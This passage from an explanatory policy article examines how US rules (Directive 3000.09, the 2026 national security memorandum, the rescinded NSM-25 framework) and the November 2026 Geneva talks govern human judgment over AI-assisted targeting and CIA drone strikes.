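Nothing in the public findings suggests that software chose Ahmadi. People made the decision and admitted the mistake, but no one was punished. That may have been fair if they acted reasonably under great pressure, given what they knew. But the armed forces were judging their own members, and an organisation that does so can always blame the process instead of a person.

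Even so, Ahmadi's relatives got much more than the families in Waziristan did. They know which force killed him and roughly why, and the Pentagon offered them payments. Journalists could reach the house within days, whereas they could seldom enter Pakistan's tribal areas. The Pentagon also had to respond, because it had already announced the strike as a success. If the CIA had carried out the strike covertly, the government could have refused to comment. But acknowledging a strike doesn't guarantee an explanation, since the Pentagon has withheld its investigation of the school strike in Minab.

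### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The main American rule on human decisions is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the department issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons, but senior civilian and military officials must normally approve such a weapon before development begins and again before anyone uses it. Some systems are exempt from this approval, including certain defences that shoot down incoming missiles under human supervision.

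The US government chose the word "appropriate" because it is flexible. In a 2018 paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, the government explained that the appropriate level of human judgment depends on the weapon, the kind of warfare and even the particular function. It added that human judgment does not require a person to control the weapon by hand.

A commander might send armed drones into a valley for six hours to destroy any missile launcher they find. She has chosen the area, the time limit and the type of target, but nobody will approve each attack. The directive could allow this if the weapon has passed its tests and there are no civilians in the valley. A stricter rule would make it hard to use a ship's defences when the crew have only seconds to respond. But the directive's flexibility gives outsiders little basis for saying that an officer has broken it.

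The directive may already have changed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, ordered an update by 3 September and a review every year after that. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) warned that the update could radically change the American approach. Nguyen and Horowitz were calmer in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who also worked on the West Point experiment, thought an update made sense given the pace of technical change and that much depended on wording nobody had yet seen.

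The military's targeting manual offers some evidence of where policy is heading. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revised edition that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 but did not publish. According to the manual, humans initiate actions now, but in future systems "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". On Parasuraman and colleagues' scale, this would be a move from level five, where the computer waits for approval, to level six or higher. The manual adds that the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". It also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply any.

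A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official was describing the present, so this does not necessarily contradict the manual's chapter, which is about the future.

### No published rule for the CIA

Directive 3000.09 applies to the Defense Department, and the CIA is a separate agency. A drone that the Air Force developed and the CIA later used may have gone through the military's review, but the directive would not require that review for a weapon the CIA bought or adapted for itself.

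The 2013 rules came closest to requiring a human decision at the CIA, since the agency's head or the president had to approve each name. But they were meant to settle which official decided, and their public text did not bar that official from relying on a computer's score. They are no longer in force. In early 2025, news reports said that Trump had loosened the limits he inherited from Joe Biden.

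In October 2024 Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI, known as NSM-25. AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, describes it as establishing frameworks for governing the technology. An accompanying document, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, set limits that covered the intelligence agencies as well as the armed forces. Three of them bear on targeting:

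- Agencies could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before an attack, or to identify civilians who might be present, unless they had tested it rigorously and trained people oversaw it.
- They could not circulate intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without a clear warning to readers.
- They could not remove the human from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

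The framework did not require a person to approve each drone strike, but its first limit would have barred officials planning one from relying on untested software to conclude that a house contained no children.

Trump's June 2026 memorandum rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The framework almost certainly lapsed as well, because it was written to accompany NSM-25, although the memorandum does not name it.

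The new memorandum is addressed to the director of the CIA, among others, and covers all the intelligence agencies. It requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. This definition doesn't require approval before an attack, so switching a weapon off after its first mistake could satisfy it. The memorandum also makes commanders and agency heads accountable, but the obligations it lists in that passage concern free speech, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and the rights and privacy of Americans, and none is a duty to foreigners whom the CIA might kill.

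Commentators disagree about how much has changed. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the American privacy group EPIC accuses the administration of paying lip service to constitutional rights. Horowitz sees more continuity than change because both presidents' memoranda made people in the chain of command responsible, but he doubts that many will trust this White House to apply the policy. On targeting, EPIC's concern seems justified if the framework has gone, because a general duty of accountability does not replace a specific limit on what software may do.

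Trump ordered a classified annex and a new policy for AI in national security systems, both within 90 days, so the CIA may have specific secret limits, including a rule that requires a human decision. The brother in Waziristan could not rely on such a rule because he was not allowed to read it.

According to Nguyen, a former NSA official, the AI firm Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. The memorandum now directs agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against its policies, so suppliers will find such terms harder to keep. Nguyen wants Congress to write the revised weapons rules into law once they appear. Such a law would cover the CIA only if Congress chose to include it.

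### Two more years in Geneva

A treaty could also bind the CIA, because a state that accepts one must comply as a whole, including its intelligence agencies as well as its army. Governments have discussed a treaty on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

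The parties met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 for a review conference, held every five years. A group of government experts had already agreed on elements of a possible set of rules but had not settled whether they would be binding.

Campaigners wanted negotiations to begin at once. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and the Stop Killer Robots coalition, called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross also wanted a binding treaty. It proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people directly or whose effects users cannot predict, and restricting others. Cordula Droege, a Red Cross official quoted in The News International's *AI weapons could soon be impossible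 to control, Red Cross warns*, said the aim was not to ban every autonomous weapon.

The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reports that Russia held up the conference on its first day by objecting to letting observers such as the European Union and campaign groups take part in the debate. The objection left the meeting without an agenda. The United States also opposed binding rules. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reports that it proposed non-binding guidelines, which would take five years to draft. Diplomats quoted in Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of a *Guardian* article, said that Russia had obstructed the talks deliberately, whereas the Americans had looked for a text that everyone could accept.

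The two countries were in a small minority. In October a committee of the UN General Assembly had voted 163 to 5 for a resolution calling for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and nine states, including China, abstained. Fewer countries supported a binding treaty, around 100 according to Khaama Press. Reports conflict on France and Germany. IBTimes UK lists both among the states that wanted a timetable for binding rules, while Antena 3 lists them among those that opposed a new binding law.

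The conference ended before dawn on Saturday with a compromise. The experts will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend its legal form. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the states agreed to "develop" an instrument instead. According to Anews, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

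States that want a treaty sooner could negotiate one outside the convention, which requires consensus. States banned cluster bombs this way in 2008, and Anews reports that campaigners have suggested the General Assembly as a forum for the new treaty. But a treaty binds only the states that join it. The United States never joined the cluster bomb treaty and would probably stay out of this one too, so the new treaty would probably not restrain the CIA.

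### Why drones and targeting software may fall outside the rules

Even if the United States accepted a strict treaty on autonomous weapons, most of what this debate is about might not change. Both the Pentagon and the campaigners ask whether the machine selects and attacks the target by itself. A rule built on that test treats three ways of killing the same man very differently:

| How the man dies | Who selects him | Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | Ban proposed by the Red Cross |
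|---|---|---|---|
| A crew watch him and guide a missile to him with a laser | People | Exempts missiles that an operator guides by hand | Does not apply |
| Software proposes his name, an official approves it and a crew fire | An official, at least formally | Does not treat this as an autonomous weapon | Does not apply |
| A drone searches for men who fit a description and attacks one | The drone | Normally requires senior review | Applies |

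Rules meant to keep a person in the decision to strike reasonably exclude the Predator, because its crew are already part of that decision. People who object to the CIA's strikes on other grounds need different rules, such as limits on who may be killed and a duty to report deaths.

Software that recommends targets is a harder case. The directive allows a weapon to count as *semi-autonomous* even if software finds, tracks and ranks possible targets, as long as an operator keeps control over which ones to attack. A treaty about weapons might not cover the software, which may run in an office far from any weapon. Governments have a practical reason to limit the rules to weapons, because a rule covering every program that sorts intelligence would include ordinary databases and maps.

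These rules therefore depend on the operator having real control. If an official approved a file in 20 seconds without seeing the evidence behind it, a lawyer could reasonably argue from the directive's wording that the software selected the man and the official only released the weapon. To make that argument about a CIA strike, the lawyer would need to know how long the review took and what was on the official's screen. American courts have allowed the agency to keep that kind of record secret.
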